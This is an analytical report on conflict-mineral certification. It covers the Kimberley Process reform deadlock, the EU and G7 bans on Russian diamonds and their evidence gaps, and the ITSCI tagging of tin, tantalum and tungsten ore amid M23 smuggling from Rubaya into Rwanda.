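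IMPACT stayed for another six years. It sought a definition of conflict diamonds that included abuses by governments and private security firms, according to Rapaport's *Non-Profit Quits Kimberley Process*. It left at the annual meeting in Brisbane in December 2017, after a year in which participants were supposed to discuss reforms. Its director, Joanne Lebert, told the participants, "Consumers are being sold something that is not real," according to IMPACT's *Founding civil society member announces it is leaving Kimberley Process* (2017).

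The World Diamond Council said it was "saddened" by the departures but that reform "requires patience, openness, and compromise". It shared several of the campaigners' aims, including a broader definition of conflict diamonds and stronger reviews. It also wanted a permanent secretariat to follow up on recommendations. Lebert doubted that a secretariat would achieve much while governments still decided by consensus. The scheme has since set up a secretariat in Botswana, but participants still cannot agree on the definition.

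Ten campaign groups, most of them African, remained in the coalition after IMPACT left. Lebert said they were "equally dissatisfied". IPIS said the Brisbane meeting had not resolved its concerns, but continued to press for reform as a member of the coalition. In February 2018 the coalition met in Antwerp and reaffirmed its core mandate, according to the Kimberley Process (2018).

Observers can still present evidence to governments and take part in reviews, but their presence may make the certificates look more trustworthy than they are. Bieri thought the scheme would lack credibility without campaign groups, and that the smaller groups depended on government funding to contribute.

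In 2025 the chair, Bin Sulayem, accused the coalition of showing a film that featured a "known criminal" from Lesotho. The coalition called the accusation baseless and said it had put a coalition member at serious risk, according to Gems2Jewellery's *Civil Society Questions the "Breakthrough"*. Bin Sulayem maintained that the criminal case was a matter of public record.

### The 2025 proposal and the deadlock in Dubai

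Earlier attempts to broaden the definition had failed too. A three-year reform effort ended in New Delhi in 2019 without agreement, and in 2022 the Council's president told participants that another failure was "not an option". Russia's invasion of Ukraine that year made the question of state violence more urgent, because Russia is a major diamond producer and both countries belong to the scheme.

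A new three-year effort seemed close to success in May 2025, when the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed wording that the Council said had broad support. The text that participants considered in Dubai that November would have added armed conflict and "systematic or widespread violence" to the definition and formally recognised mining communities. It covered militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state actors, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025).

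The EU wanted violence by states included as well. The table compares the definition in force with the two alternatives.

| Who uses the violence | Definition since 2003 | Text proposed in 2025 | EU position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels fighting a legitimate government | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Mercenaries or mine guards, if the violence is systematic or widespread | Only if they are rebels' allies | Covered | Covered |
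| Soldiers killing miners, as in Marange | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if systematic or widespread |
| A government waging war on another country | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The proposed text would have improved on the old definition in some places, such as the Central African Republic, where IPIS says diamonds traded by the Russian mercenary group Wagner still receive certificates. But it would not have covered the army's killings in Marange, the case that had done the most to expose the old definition's weakness.

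IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that many African producers argued that including state forces would politicise the scheme and undermine national sovereignty. A government could also lose its diamond income if others judged that its army had used excessive force. The World Diamond Council, too, thought that state decisions and national security were outside the scheme's authority. Its president at the time, Feriel Zerouki, said that holding up the reform over these issues implied that African miners' safety mattered less than other people's.

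*Kimberley Process* (2025), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), said proceeds from rough diamonds must never fund "conflicts of any kind". The service also regretted that participants had been unable to discuss how Russian diamonds were paying for the war in Ukraine. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition agreed that the definition of conflict diamonds should cover states. Its *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) accused many participants of treating violence as a problem only when governments were not responsible.

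People who were there disagreed about who had blocked the reform. Bin Sulayem (2025), in *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*, said 30 participants supported a new definition and only four refused. He blamed the four for bringing "a foreign geopolitical matter" into the scheme. But the coalition said "vetoes came from all sides".

Both accounts can be true, because governments that wanted to include state violence could block the narrower text, and those that opposed including it could block a broader one. Bin Sulayem did not name the four that opposed the narrower text, but if the EU was among them, they represented at least 30 countries. Under Izhakoff's 75% rule, a vote of 30 to 4 would have passed that text, which would again have left out cases like Marange.

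Changing the definition might not have made much difference either. The coalition pointed out that participants would still have to decide which diamonds met the new definition, and that under the current system someone would veto any decision. Even if the definition covered Russia's army, the scheme would therefore need Russia's consent to apply it to Russian diamonds.

### New Delhi, 2026

When participants met again in New Delhi on 30 November 2026, the Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked them for an immediate decision. "We don't need three more years of back and forth," he said. The meeting ended on 4 December with the definition unchanged. VanderLinden did not say who had prevented agreement.

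The civil society coalition said participants could not even agree whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds financing Russia's war, IDEX Online reported. Participants did adopt four administrative decisions, including a procedure for maintaining the scheme's leadership when it has no vice-chair, according to IANS. The Council plans to ask Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027, to reconsider the definition.

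## Russian diamonds: proving origin against a major producer

Russia can block any Kimberley Process action against its diamonds, so governments that wanted to stop buying them had to build their own scheme. In December 2023 the Group of Seven (G7) agreed to ban imports of Russian diamonds, and the EU passed its own ban the same month.

Russia mines more diamonds than any other country. In 2025 it produced 31.5 million carats worth $2.72 billion, about 32% of world output by weight and 30% by value, according to EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026).

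### Why Russian stones have valid certificates

Traders in Ivorian stones needed another country's papers, but exporters of Russian stones do not. Russia belongs to the Kimberley Process, and the certificate for a parcel straight from Russia correctly names Russia as the origin. Russian stones also fall outside the definition of conflict diamonds because no rebels control the country's mines, most of which belong to the state-controlled company Alrosa.

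Buyers lose track of a diamond's origin later, when traders mix parcels and factories polish the stones. IPIS's *A tale of two diamond certification schemes* reports that mixed-origin certificates, which don't have to name the countries, accompanied over 65% of the rough diamond trade by volume in 2023. Factories in India cut more than 90% of the world's diamonds, and polished stones don't need a Kimberley certificate. A jeweller who promises to avoid Russian diamonds may therefore be unable to identify them.

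IPIS partly blames the Kimberley Process for the lack of better records. Nearly a decade earlier, the OECD had considered writing due diligence guidance for diamonds, like its guidance for gold. The Kimberley Process chair at the time stopped the work, arguing that the scheme already covered the subject. Alrosa had a seat on the board of the World Diamond Council, although it reported in its own newsletters that it sponsored a submarine in Russia's Black Sea fleet.

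### The bans and their size limits

Since 1 January 2024, the EU has banned imports of diamonds that originate in Russia or are exported from there, according to the European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025). The ban also covers diamonds from other countries that pass through Russia on their way to the EU.

On 1 March 2024 the EU extended its ban to Russian diamonds cut in other countries if they weighed at least 1 carat. On 1 September it lowered the limit to 0.5 carats. Industrial diamonds are exempt from every stage of the ban.

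The limit applies to the stone's weight when it reaches the EU, and polishing often removes half the weight or more. An importer can therefore lawfully bring in a 0.45-carat polished diamond that an Indian factory cut from a 1-carat Russian stone. The limit spares traders the cost of documenting very small stones, but it leaves Russia a legal route into the EU for part of its output.

Jewellery is another gap. The EU bans diamond jewellery from Russia but has postponed a ban on jewellery made elsewhere with Russian diamonds.

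### The checkpoint in Antwerp

Since March 2024, rough diamonds above the size limit have had to enter the EU through the Diamond Office in Antwerp, where Belgian officials examine the papers and the stones. This changed little for most European importers, because Belgium already handled 99.99% of the EU's rough diamond imports.

If officials accept the evidence, they issue a "G7 certificate", a 35-digit number that goes on the import declaration and into a registry. An importer who brings the same stones back into the EU does not need to have them verified again. Other G7 countries accept the certificate as evidence that the stones are not Russian, although they may have further requirements.

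The importer must also present a Kimberley certificate. Since March 2025 the EU has refused mixed-origin certificates that do not list every country where the stones were mined, unless the stones already have a G7 certificate or count as old stock. The importer must supply the names of the buyer and seller, the weight and value of the stones, the number of parcels and their route.

The list of countries makes it riskier to hide Russian stones, because a government has to sign a specific false statement instead of leaving the origin blank. But the government that issues a certificate for a mixed parcel may depend on the trader's records. If a trader in Dubai adds Russian stones to a parcel from Angola and Botswana and leaves Russia off the list, officials in Antwerp can check the total weight against the papers and find nothing wrong.

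### Statements for polished stones

Since January 2026, importers of polished diamonds of 0.5 carats or more have had to sign a "Due Diligence Statement on Diamond Origin". The signer declares that the stones were not mined or processed in Russia, and that the company took reasonable steps to check this and to separate traceable stones from those of unknown origin.

The Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC), the city's diamond trade body, says in its *EU Import Guidelines* (2025) that importers must keep each statement for five years and show supporting evidence if officials ask. G7 certificates are strong evidence. An importer without them can offer Kimberley certificates for the original rough stones, backed by invoices, customs declarations and transport papers.

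AWDC describes this as an obligation of effort, not of result, so an importer who asked sensible questions and kept the answers may have met the duty even if a stone turns out to be Russian. AWDC spokesperson Ine Tassignon told JCK that importers who ask a supplier about origin "have to keep the email that proves that you asked".

The new rule is stricter than the one before 2026, which only required importers of polished stones to attest that they were not buying Russian diamonds. But it still relies on what ISO would call a first-party statement, and the importer's evidence may consist mainly of what the supplier said. Belgian officials began random spot checks on 4 May 2026, according to AWDC's *UPDATE Spotchecks by the FPS Economy on imports of polished diamonds*. These checks should catch importers who made no enquiries, but are less likely to catch one whose supplier provided consistent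 false papers.

### Stones bought before the ban

Dealers around the world already held Russian diamonds when the bans began, along with many stones of unknown origin. The EU exempts, or "grandfathers", stones that were outside Russia before the relevant ban took effect. For a stone between 0.5 and 1 carat cut outside Russia, for example, the cut-off is 1 September 2024. JCK reported that the EU denied the exemption was a concession, arguing that "these stocks no longer provide revenue to Russia".

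Importers have to prove the date instead of the origin. For rough stones held outside the EU, they need evidence that the stones had entered another country before the cut-off. For polished stones, they can show that by then a factory in that country had finished them or that they were already there in polished form. Dealers can also choose to register stock held in Belgium. Officials in Antwerp inspect registered stones before export and issue a number that the dealer can use to bring them back.

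Dealers could use old invoices to pass off new stones as old stock. Suppose a dealer owned 1,000 carats of Russian diamonds before the ban and later sold them in China. The dealer could buy another 1,000 carats from Russia and present the old invoice for them in Europe, and the weight would match. This is the same weakness as the tin mine's spare quota, except that genuine old stock shrinks as dealers sell it. Officials would therefore have reason to be suspicious if dealers were still claiming large exemptions several years after the ban.

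The United States also allows old stock in, but under a temporary waiver. It had planned to end these imports on 1 September 2025 but extended the waiver by a year, according to Diamond World's *US extends deadline for Russian diamond import ban by one year*. In August 2026 it extended the waiver again, to 1 September 2027, according to IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027*.

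### What tracing technology can establish

The EU originally planned to require much more than signed statements. IPIS reported in early 2024 that all rough diamonds above 0.5 carats would have to be registered on a blockchain by September of that year, so that buyers could trace them from "the mine to the finger". According to Securing Industry, the system would also link each certified rough diamond to the polished stones that came from it.

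Private companies such as Tracr and Everledger already run digital ledgers for diamonds, and EU importers may use their records as evidence. Everledger's founder, Leanne Kemp, told JCK some years ago that if a thief tried to sell a stolen diamond that was in the company's database, a gem laboratory could recognise it and alert the insurer. This worked because someone had recorded the stone before it was stolen. A ledger can similarly show that a diamond is one that a mine registered earlier, provided that the mine's entry was honest and that someone can match the stone to its record.

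Scanning can provide that match. A scanner records a rough stone's shape and internal flaws, and software can use them to work out which polished stones a factory could have cut from it. A scan at the mine, under independent supervision, would be good evidence of origin. If the stone is first scanned in Antwerp, the scan only lets officials identify it from then on, and they would still rely on documents for everything that happened before.

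If individual stones are not scanned, a cutting factory can substitute some Russian diamonds for certified ones. As with ore, an auditor has to assume how much weight processing removes, and a factory that loses more than the assumed amount can make up the difference with Russian stones. It could also sell its certified stones in a country that does not require proof of origin, and use their papers for Russian ones.

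Laboratory tests are less useful for diamonds than for gold or tin ore. A standard grading report gives a diamond's weight, colour, clarity and cut, which help identify the stone but do not show which country it came from. Experts can sometimes recognise a large parcel of rough diamonds from a single deposit, but even then they can be unsure, as they were about the parcel with Ghanaian papers in Dubai. Sorting and polishing remove most of the clues they use. No routine laboratory test can reliably show which country a single polished diamond came from if it has no earlier record.

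Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, said in November 2026 that he could not imagine how anyone could check every diamond, according to Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026). He has an obvious interest in discouraging such checks. He is largely right about current practice for polished stones, because the EU has no test for origin and instead checks importers' efforts to establish it. Checking every large stone would be more feasible if mines scanned each one before its first sale, but Alrosa's competitors would have to do most of the scanning.

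### Objections from producers and traders

African governments complained that the G7 had designed the scheme without them. At the Kimberley Process meeting in November 2023, the African Diamond Producers Association accused the G7 of holding the process hostage over geopolitics. Producing countries feared that new checks would add costs and harm their diamond industries. IPIS says that G7 officials first replied that the measures were only about Russia and did not concern African producers.

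An importer can show that a stone is not Russian only by showing where it came from, so the burden of proof falls on every other producer. It is heaviest for artisanal miners, who produce an estimated 10–20% of the world's diamonds by volume and rarely have the records or equipment of a large mining company. IPIS warned that traders might avoid countries with many small-scale miners because avoiding them would be easier than tracing their stones.

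A single checkpoint in Europe could also redirect trade. IPIS expected the scheme to send a substantial share of global production through Belgium, at least in its early phases. Many African diamonds reached the world market through Dubai, whose traders stood to lose business to Antwerp. Indian factories would have to keep certified stones apart from the Russian ones they could still lawfully cut for other customers. IPIS thought some of the opposition came from people who had little to gain from a more transparent trade, but others faced real costs.

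The G7 responded by promising in December 2023 to consult producing countries. In November 2024 it agreed to help Botswana set up its own certification point, according to the European Commission's *Botswana to establish export certification point for rough diamonds with G7 collaboration* (2024). Certifying diamonds in Botswana would avoid a detour to Antwerp, and it should produce better evidence because officials could examine the stones before they passed through several traders. This would be harder in a country where thousands of diggers sell to informal buyers.

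Companies in the diamond trade mainly asked for more time. De Beers, Alrosa's main competitor, was among those that wanted a longer transition (Freedman, 2024, *EU Adds Key Exemptions to Russian Diamond Sanctions*). In early 2025, AWDC said there was still "considerable uncertainty" about how the tracing system would work and who would run it, according to JewelBuzz. When the EU later decided not to require a digital platform, Tassignon said traders were relieved. The larger companies had made good progress with their own systems, but some smaller ones had not started.

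### Repeated postponements

The EU first planned to make full tracing compulsory from September 2024, but postponed it to March 2025 and then to January 2026. The Council of the European Union, which represents member governments, said it needed the second delay to work with the G7 and other countries on "governance issues", according to Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs*. It also wanted to monitor whether G7 members were applying similar rules. If Antwerp demanded much more evidence than New York, traders could send their stones to New York.

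The third deadline was supposed to require companies to use approved tracing systems in their daily work, according to AWDC's *Update on the G7 Sanctions*. Two weeks before the deadline, the European Commission said that countries' evidence requirements were still inconsistent and that it would accept documents instead. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union changed the law to match. Importers of polished diamonds now have to provide due diligence statements "instead of certificates", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

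| Measure | First planned date | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on diamonds from Russia | January 2024 | In force |
| EU ban on Russian stones cut elsewhere | March 2024 | In force; limit lowered to 0.5 carats in September 2024 |
| Antwerp checks on rough diamonds | March 2024 | In operation |
| Countries of origin listed for mixed parcels | March 2025 | In force |
| Compulsory digital tracing | September 2024 | Postponed three times; no date |
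| Signed statements for polished stones | January 2026 | In force, with spot checks since May 2026 |
| EU ban on jewellery made elsewhere with Russian stones | September 2024 | Postponed; no date as of December 2025 |
| End of the US waiver for old stock | September 2025 | Now September 2027 |

The trade journalist Jeffay (2025), in *Stricter Rules to Outlaw Russian Diamonds*, described the signed statements as an interim step towards digital tracing. Russia's finance ministry says that the G7 failed to set up its own system for checking origin, and that such a system cannot work because Russia is too important to the market (RBC, *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов*, 2026). This overstates the case, since Antwerp does check rough diamonds. But the G7 has not built the planned link between rough and polished stones, which would have addressed the largest gap in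 the evidence.

### Effects on Russian sales

The European Commission estimated that Russia earned about €4 billion a year from diamonds before the ban, including about €1.5 billion from direct sales to the EU. Russia therefore had to find new buyers for more than a third of its diamonds by value, or stockpile them.

Russia seems to have found buyers for most of its diamonds. Kommersant reported that Russian production fell by 15.5% in 2025, while exports fell by only 2% by weight. The production figure implies a drop of nearly 6 million carats, from about 37 million in 2024. Exports should have fallen sharply too if the ban had left miners unable to sell abroad. Kommersant says companies cut production to support prices, and they probably sold from stock meanwhile. But the comparison starts in 2024, when the ban was already in force, so it does not show how much exports fell at first.

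Moiseev says the market has consolidated around the Gulf states, India and, to some extent, China. These countries have not joined the ban, so selling to them does not require smuggling.

Alrosa mined 11.8 million carats in the first half of 2026, just 0.8% less than a year earlier, according to Kommersant. But its revenue fell by 33%, which Kommersant attributes to lower diamond prices and a stronger rouble. The company lost 9.54 billion roubles, after making a profit of 40.6 billion a year earlier, according to Vedomosti's *«Алроса» завершила полугодие с чистым убытком в 9,5 млрд рублей* (2026).

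The ban may have contributed to these losses, but producers outside Russia have struggled as well. *Businesses adapt as diamond industry evolves* (Jardim, 2026) reported that companies throughout the natural diamond industry were coping with changing consumer tastes and economic uncertainty. Laboratory-grown diamonds, which are much cheaper to make, compete with natural stones from every country. Analysts also told Kommersant that De Beers was destabilising the market by increasing its sales.

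To separate the effect of the ban, researchers would need to compare prices for similar stones:

effect on price = (change for Russian stones) − (change for similar stones from elsewhere)

For example, if prices fell by 40% for Russian stones and by 30% for similar stones from Botswana, the difference would be ten percentage points. Even that difference could overstate Russia's loss, because the ban might raise the price of Botswanan stones by making them more attractive to G7 buyers.

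National averages cannot replace this comparison, because mines produce stones of different sizes and qualities. Russia's production in 2025 was worth about $86 a carat, roughly 10% less than the average of about $95 for the rest of the world, but the averages would probably differ even without a ban.

Even perfect certification could have only a limited effect on Russia's income. Suppose the world produces 100 identical diamonds, 32 of them Russian, and buyers in countries that ban Russian diamonds want 60. They can buy all 60 from the 68 non-Russian stones, leaving buyers elsewhere to take the other eight and all 32 Russian stones. Russia still sells everything it mines, even though every certificate is accurate. It would lose money only if its remaining customers used their stronger position to demand a discount, or if the new trade routes cost more.

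Diamonds differ in size and quality, and buyers in G7 countries might have to pay more for the kinds that come mainly from Russia. Moiseev predicts they will. The European Commission acknowledges that the ban can be effective only if countries that make up most of the world's retail market apply it.

IPIS doubts that cutting Russia's income would alone have justified so much effort, and says that governments and jewellers also wanted to assure customers that they were not buying Russian diamonds. The ban could provide that assurance even if Russia sold every stone elsewhere, but the assurance depends on evidence of origin, which is weakest for the polished stones that customers buy.

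Future export figures will be harder to interpret because any fall in Russia's exports of rough diamonds may now result from its own rules. In August 2026, Russia announced an 8% duty on these exports and required mining companies to offer their stones to approved Russian cutters first, according to IDEX Online's *Russia Curbs Open Rough Market, Introduces 8% Export Duty on Diamonds*.

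## Tin, tantalum and tungsten: mine tags in Congo and Rwanda

The International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI) is the main tracing scheme for tin, tantalum and tungsten in Central Africa. It began in 2010 and operates in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Rwanda and elsewhere in the region. Tracing starts at the mine, where an official closes each bag of ore with a numbered tag. Officials in Antwerp, by contrast, first see a rough diamond after it has left the mine, often after several sales.

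The three metals come from the ores cassiterite (tin), coltan (tantalum) and wolframite (tungsten). Most of the recent controversy is about coltan, because rebels captured one of the world's richest coltan fields in 2024. Manufacturers use tantalum mainly in capacitors, small components that store electric charge in phones, laptops and cars.

### How a bag gets its tags

A mine needs approval before it can receive tags. In the DRC, joint teams of officials, UN staff and civil society groups visit mines to look for armed groups, child labour and other abuses, and the government grades each site green, yellow or red. ITSCI collects its own information about a site, including how much ore it seems able to produce.

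Suppose diggers at an approved mine fill a 50-kilogram bag with coltan. A government mining agency official weighs the bag, closes it with a numbered tag, and writes the tag number, weight, date and mine in a logbook. A trader buys that bag and several others, cleans the ore and repacks it. An official then removes the mine tags, closes the new bags with trader tags, and records which mine tags each trader tag replaces. If the logbooks are complete, a buyer can trace a trader tag to one mine or a short list of mines.

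ITSCI enters the logbook records in a database, which its staff can check for duplicate tag numbers, bags that gained weight in transit, and mines whose output suddenly jumped. When they find a problem, they open an incident report, ask the companies and officials concerned to respond, and publish a summary. In the most serious cases, known as level 1, buyers may have to drop the supplier. ITSCI can also withhold tags from a mining area, suspend an exporter, or cancel the tags on stolen ore.

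A levy on traded ore funds ITSCI, so it loses income when it suspends a busy exporter. The tantalum industry's trade association, T.I.C., helps oversee ITSCI, and some of the smelters that buy the ore belong to both organisations. ITSCI has a good reason to keep trade open, since a boycott of the whole region would hurt honest miners. But an inspector with no stake in the volume of trade would be better placed to decide when to stop it.

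### How smuggled ore gets a genuine tag

A tag identifies a bag, not the ore inside it. Smugglers can put a mine's spare tags on bags of ore from elsewhere, as with the tin mine registered for three times its true output. Traders can also add smuggled ore when they open tagged bags to clean and repack the contents.

Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) cites four traders who said that coltan they had smuggled into Rwanda from Rubaya, a mining area in the eastern DRC, received ITSCI tags after they sold it to the scheme's members. One said the exporter put the tags on and "thus it becomes Rwandan coltan".

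Only officials from Rwanda's mining board are supposed to attach the tags, but in at least two cases the buyers did it themselves. Another smuggler said he could call the mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. A trader said he received his tags in Kibumba, on the Congolese side of the border, so his ore had Rwandan tags before it entered Rwanda. The mining board did not answer Global Witness's request for comment.

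These accounts come from anonymous sources who make their living illegally. The sources agree that smuggled ore gets tagged, but their accounts cannot establish how much of Rwanda's tagged ore is foreign.

Competing schemes can also let a mine obtain more tags than its output justifies. If a mine produces 10 tonnes of ore a month and gets enough tags for 10 tonnes from each of two schemes, it can tag 20 tonnes while each scheme's records look plausible. In 2025 ITSCI stopped supplying several mining companies that used more than one tracing service until they agreed on controls, according to its *3T mineral flows from the Great Lakes Region* (2026).

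### The 2022 investigation

In a 2022 report, *The ITSCI laundromat*, Global Witness had already accused ITSCI of enabling laundering. The report concluded that major Rwandan exporters had used the scheme since its launch to launder large volumes of ore from the DRC. It linked three Rwandan companies to the Swiss businessman Chris Huber, and all three appeared to be exporting smuggled Congolese coltan. Huber denies any connection with Tawotin, the only one of the three that still exports.

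The same investigation found that inside the DRC, ore linked to armed groups was entering ITSCI's supply chains near Nzibira in South Kivu province, an area where UN experts and campaigners had documented laundering since at least 2014. It also found smuggled coltan entering them in neighbouring North Kivu. Global Witness also accused ITSCI of using unfair means to protect its near-monopoly from a smaller competitor, Better Mining.

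ITSCI denied that its members had laundered massive volumes of ore through the scheme or that it had treated its competitor unfairly. It accepts that fraud happens, and ITSCI (2026) acknowledged high risks in Rwanda of both cross-border smuggling and fraud with ore mined there. The main dispute is therefore over how much foreign ore is in the tagged supply, and the capture of Rubaya gave outsiders a better chance to estimate it.

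### Rubaya under M23

The mines around Rubaya, in North Kivu's Masisi territory, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. In late 2023 the rebel movement M23 took the main roads around the town, and ITSCI suspended tagging in Masisi that December. Tagging resumed briefly in April 2024. The UN Group of Experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo (2024), which investigates breaches of UN sanctions, reported that M23 and Rwandan soldiers captured the mines on 30 April and that ITSCI suspended tagging again on 8 May. Rwanda denies backing M23 and says its army has taken "defensive measures".

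M23 then set up something like a mining ministry, which sold annual permits to diggers for $25 and to traders for $250. It also doubled the diggers' wages, which persuaded most of them to stay. Rebels patrolled the mines to make sure diggers sold only to approved traders. In September 2024 they arrested eight motorcyclists carrying 800 kilograms of coltan out by another route, along with the three traders who had hired them.

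The rebels controlled the whole road to the Rwandan border and forced local people to widen parts of it for trucks. At the border town of Kibumba, workers moved the ore into heavy trucks from Rwanda. Traders in Rwanda mixed it with locally mined ore, and the UN experts called this the most significant contamination of 3T supply chains in the region in a decade.

### How the UN experts estimated tonnage and taxes

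Because M23 allowed only one export route, witnesses could count most of the trade as it left. They told the UN experts that convoys of four or five vehicles, each able to carry up to 5 tonnes, loaded minerals twice a week. The experts estimated the total at about 120 tonnes of coltan a month from mid-May to late October 2024.

Fully loaded, those convoys could have carried between 173 and 217 tonnes a month. The experts' figure works out to an average load of about 3 tonnes per vehicle, which is plausible on poor roads, but nobody weighed the cargo. Bintou Keita, the head of the UN peacekeeping mission, separately and conservatively estimated Rubaya's production at 100 tonnes a month.

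Kitco's January 2025 report *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* gives a much lower total of at least 150 tonnes smuggled to Rwanda in 2024. This is a minimum, so it does not contradict the convoy estimate, which implies about 660 tonnes for those five and a half months alone.

The tax estimate follows from the tonnage:

monthly tax = 120,000 kilograms × $7 = $840,000

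The experts rounded this down to "at least $800,000". Shortly before, the UN Security Council had heard that the revenue was about $300,000 a month (Banchereau, 2024, *Rebel group in Congo generates $300,000 monthly in seized mining area*). With Keita's 100 tonnes, that would be a tax of $3 a kilogram, so most of the difference between the two revenue figures comes from the assumed tax rate.

Later evidence on the rate is mixed. A trader told Global Witness that the charges included $4 a kilogram for M23 and $3 for the Rwandan government. If the $7 in the UN estimate combined these two payments, M23 would have received about $480,000 a month. But M23 officials told Reuters in March 2025 that they taxed traders' purchases at 15% of their value (Levinson, Lewis and colleagues, 2025, *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*). That would be $6.60 a kilogram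 at an export price of about $44, but traders pay diggers less than the export price, so the actual tax was probably lower. M23 therefore seems to have earned at least several hundred thousand dollars a month from coltan, though $800,000 may be too high.

### Looted ore and 195 tonnes in a week

M23 captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in the eastern DRC, in early 2025. The rebels looted more than 500 tonnes of 3T ore from exporters' warehouses there. Some of the bags of ore already had ITSCI tags, which the looters tore off. ITSCI cancelled the tags and their logbooks, according to the July report of the UN Group of Experts (2025).

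Cancelling the tags stopped anyone from selling the looted ore under its original papers, but traders could still get new papers for it. Once the ore was in Rwanda, they mixed it with local production and sold it as Rwandan.

Smugglers also began using the main border crossings, usually at night. In the last week of March 2025, nine large trucks and three smaller vehicles carried minerals from Rubaya through Goma into Rwanda. The experts assumed 20 tonnes for each large truck and 5 for each smaller vehicle, which gives 195 tonnes for the week.

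The weekly figure is hard to compare with the earlier 120 tonnes a month. If trucks had crossed at that rate all year, they would have carried about 10,000 tonnes, nearly four times Rwanda's official coltan exports in 2025. That week was probably exceptional, and the trucks may not have been full or may have carried other ores as well. The experts concluded only that smuggling had continued and had probably increased.

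The July report also named a buyer, the ITSCI member Boss Mining Solution. Levinson and colleagues report that this was the first time the UN had named a company as a buyer of minerals smuggled since M23 took Rubaya. Eddy Habimana, who runs Boss Mining, said the company had "never been involved in purchasing coltan from Rubaya".

Customs records show that Boss Mining exported at least 150 tonnes of coltan in 2024, or 12.5 tonnes a month. An employee told Reuters that the company bought much of its coltan from another firm, Speck Minerals, whose two Rwandan mines produced 18 tonnes a month. That would cover all of Boss Mining's exports. But a smelter's 2018 audit put production at one of the mines at 2.3 tonnes a month, and Reuters could not verify current production at either.

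### Rwanda's rising exports

Rwanda mines coltan itself, so some of its exports are certainly legitimate. But its official exports rose to more than two and a half times their 2021 level by 2025. The table compares these exports with the amount ITSCI tagged and the amount other countries recorded importing.

| Coltan from Rwanda (tonnes) | Official exports | Tagged by ITSCI | Imports recorded abroad |
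|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,046 | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,305 | – | – |
| 2023 | 2,070 | 2,021 | – |
| 2024 | 2,384 | 2,339–2,354 | over 2,900 |
| 2025 | 2,600–2,743 | about 2,030 | about 3,300 |

The official export figures come from Rwanda's central bank. For 2025, Global Witness cites the bank's figure of 2,743 tonnes, but ITSCI cites an increase of 212 tonnes over 2024, which implies a total of about 2,600. The bank may have revised its data in between. The 2025 figures for tagged ore and for imports abroad are also calculated from the annual changes that ITSCI reports.

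Swissinfo's *UN experts warn Congo's conflict minerals slipping into global market* (2025) gives different figures, reporting that Rwanda produced 350 tonnes of tantalum in 2024 and exported 715. These are probably weights of the metal inside the ore. If the ore is 30% tantalum oxide, about a quarter of its weight is tantalum, so 715 tonnes of metal would come from roughly 2,900 tonnes of ore, which matches the imports recorded abroad. The 350 tonnes of declared production would correspond to about 1,400 tonnes of ore, about half of what Rwanda exported.

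Official exports grew most in 2023, before M23 captured the mines. Other Congolese armed groups were already entering the Rubaya mines that year, and UN experts had doubted Rwanda's production figures for much longer. M23's monopoly may therefore have expanded an existing smuggling route more than it created a new one.

ITSCI's main objection to the UN estimate of 120 tonnes a month is that smuggling at that rate would have brought 960 tonnes into Rwanda between May and December 2024, yet ITSCI's tagged exports rose by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness replies that the 2023 total already included a lot of smuggled ore. That explains part of the gap, but Congolese exporters had also been buying Rubaya's coltan legally until tagging stopped in December 2023, so the capture of Rubaya should have sent additional ore to Rwanda.

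Some of it may have left Rwanda without appearing in official exports. Other countries recorded importing at least 500 tonnes more in 2024 than Rwanda recorded exporting. Some of that difference could come from errors or from shipments that left in one year and arrived in the next. Traders may also have been holding stock, or the convoys may have carried less than the UN experts thought.

### ITSCI's defence and Rwanda's

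Another UN report, published on 5 June 2026, found that Rwanda's cassiterite exports rose 58% in 2025, from 4,859 to 7,700 tonnes. ITSCI responded in July that it had tagged only 3,326 tonnes of this, 6% less than the year before. Across all three ores, its tagged exports fell 11% while Rwanda's official total rose 33%. ITSCI concluded that its supply chains could not account for the growth, and complained that the UN experts had left out information it had given them.

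The figures support ITSCI on the growth in 2025. ITSCI also says it tagged only about half of Rwanda's 3T exports that year, but its share of coltan exports was still around three-quarters, down from nearly all in 2024. The 2,030 tonnes of coltan it tagged in 2025 were almost double Rwanda's total official coltan exports in 2021. Either Rwandan miners expanded production very quickly, or some of the tagged ore came from elsewhere.

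ITSCI told Global Witness that national totals are of limited use and that it can check plausibility better by looking at individual mines and transactions. This is reasonable, because a national total can rise by the same amount whether a new mine opens or the operators of an old one overstate its output. But ITSCI refused to share its mine-level data, citing confidentiality, and Rwanda does not publish its own. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the checks that ITSCI considers most reliable.

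The Rwanda Development Board, a government agency, has declared annual 3T production of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes. The UN Group of Experts found that figures from Rwanda's statistics institute, independent geological studies and ITSCI records contradicted this. Official exports exceeded even the board's figure, at about 10,000 tonnes in 2024 and 13,295 in 2025. Legal imports and old stock could explain some of the excess, but this is the same kind of mismatch that exposed the Republic of Congo's diamond exports.

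Rwanda's government has long denied trafficking in Congolese coltan. Its spokesperson, Yolande Makolo, said that Rwanda "operates a regulated and formalized mining sector", unlike the eastern DRC, and has invested in refining, according to Bloomberg's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says* (2025). Investment could have raised production, but eleven geologists and mining experts who work in the region told Reuters that Rwanda exports far more coltan than it mines. The government did not comment to Reuters on its coltan production.

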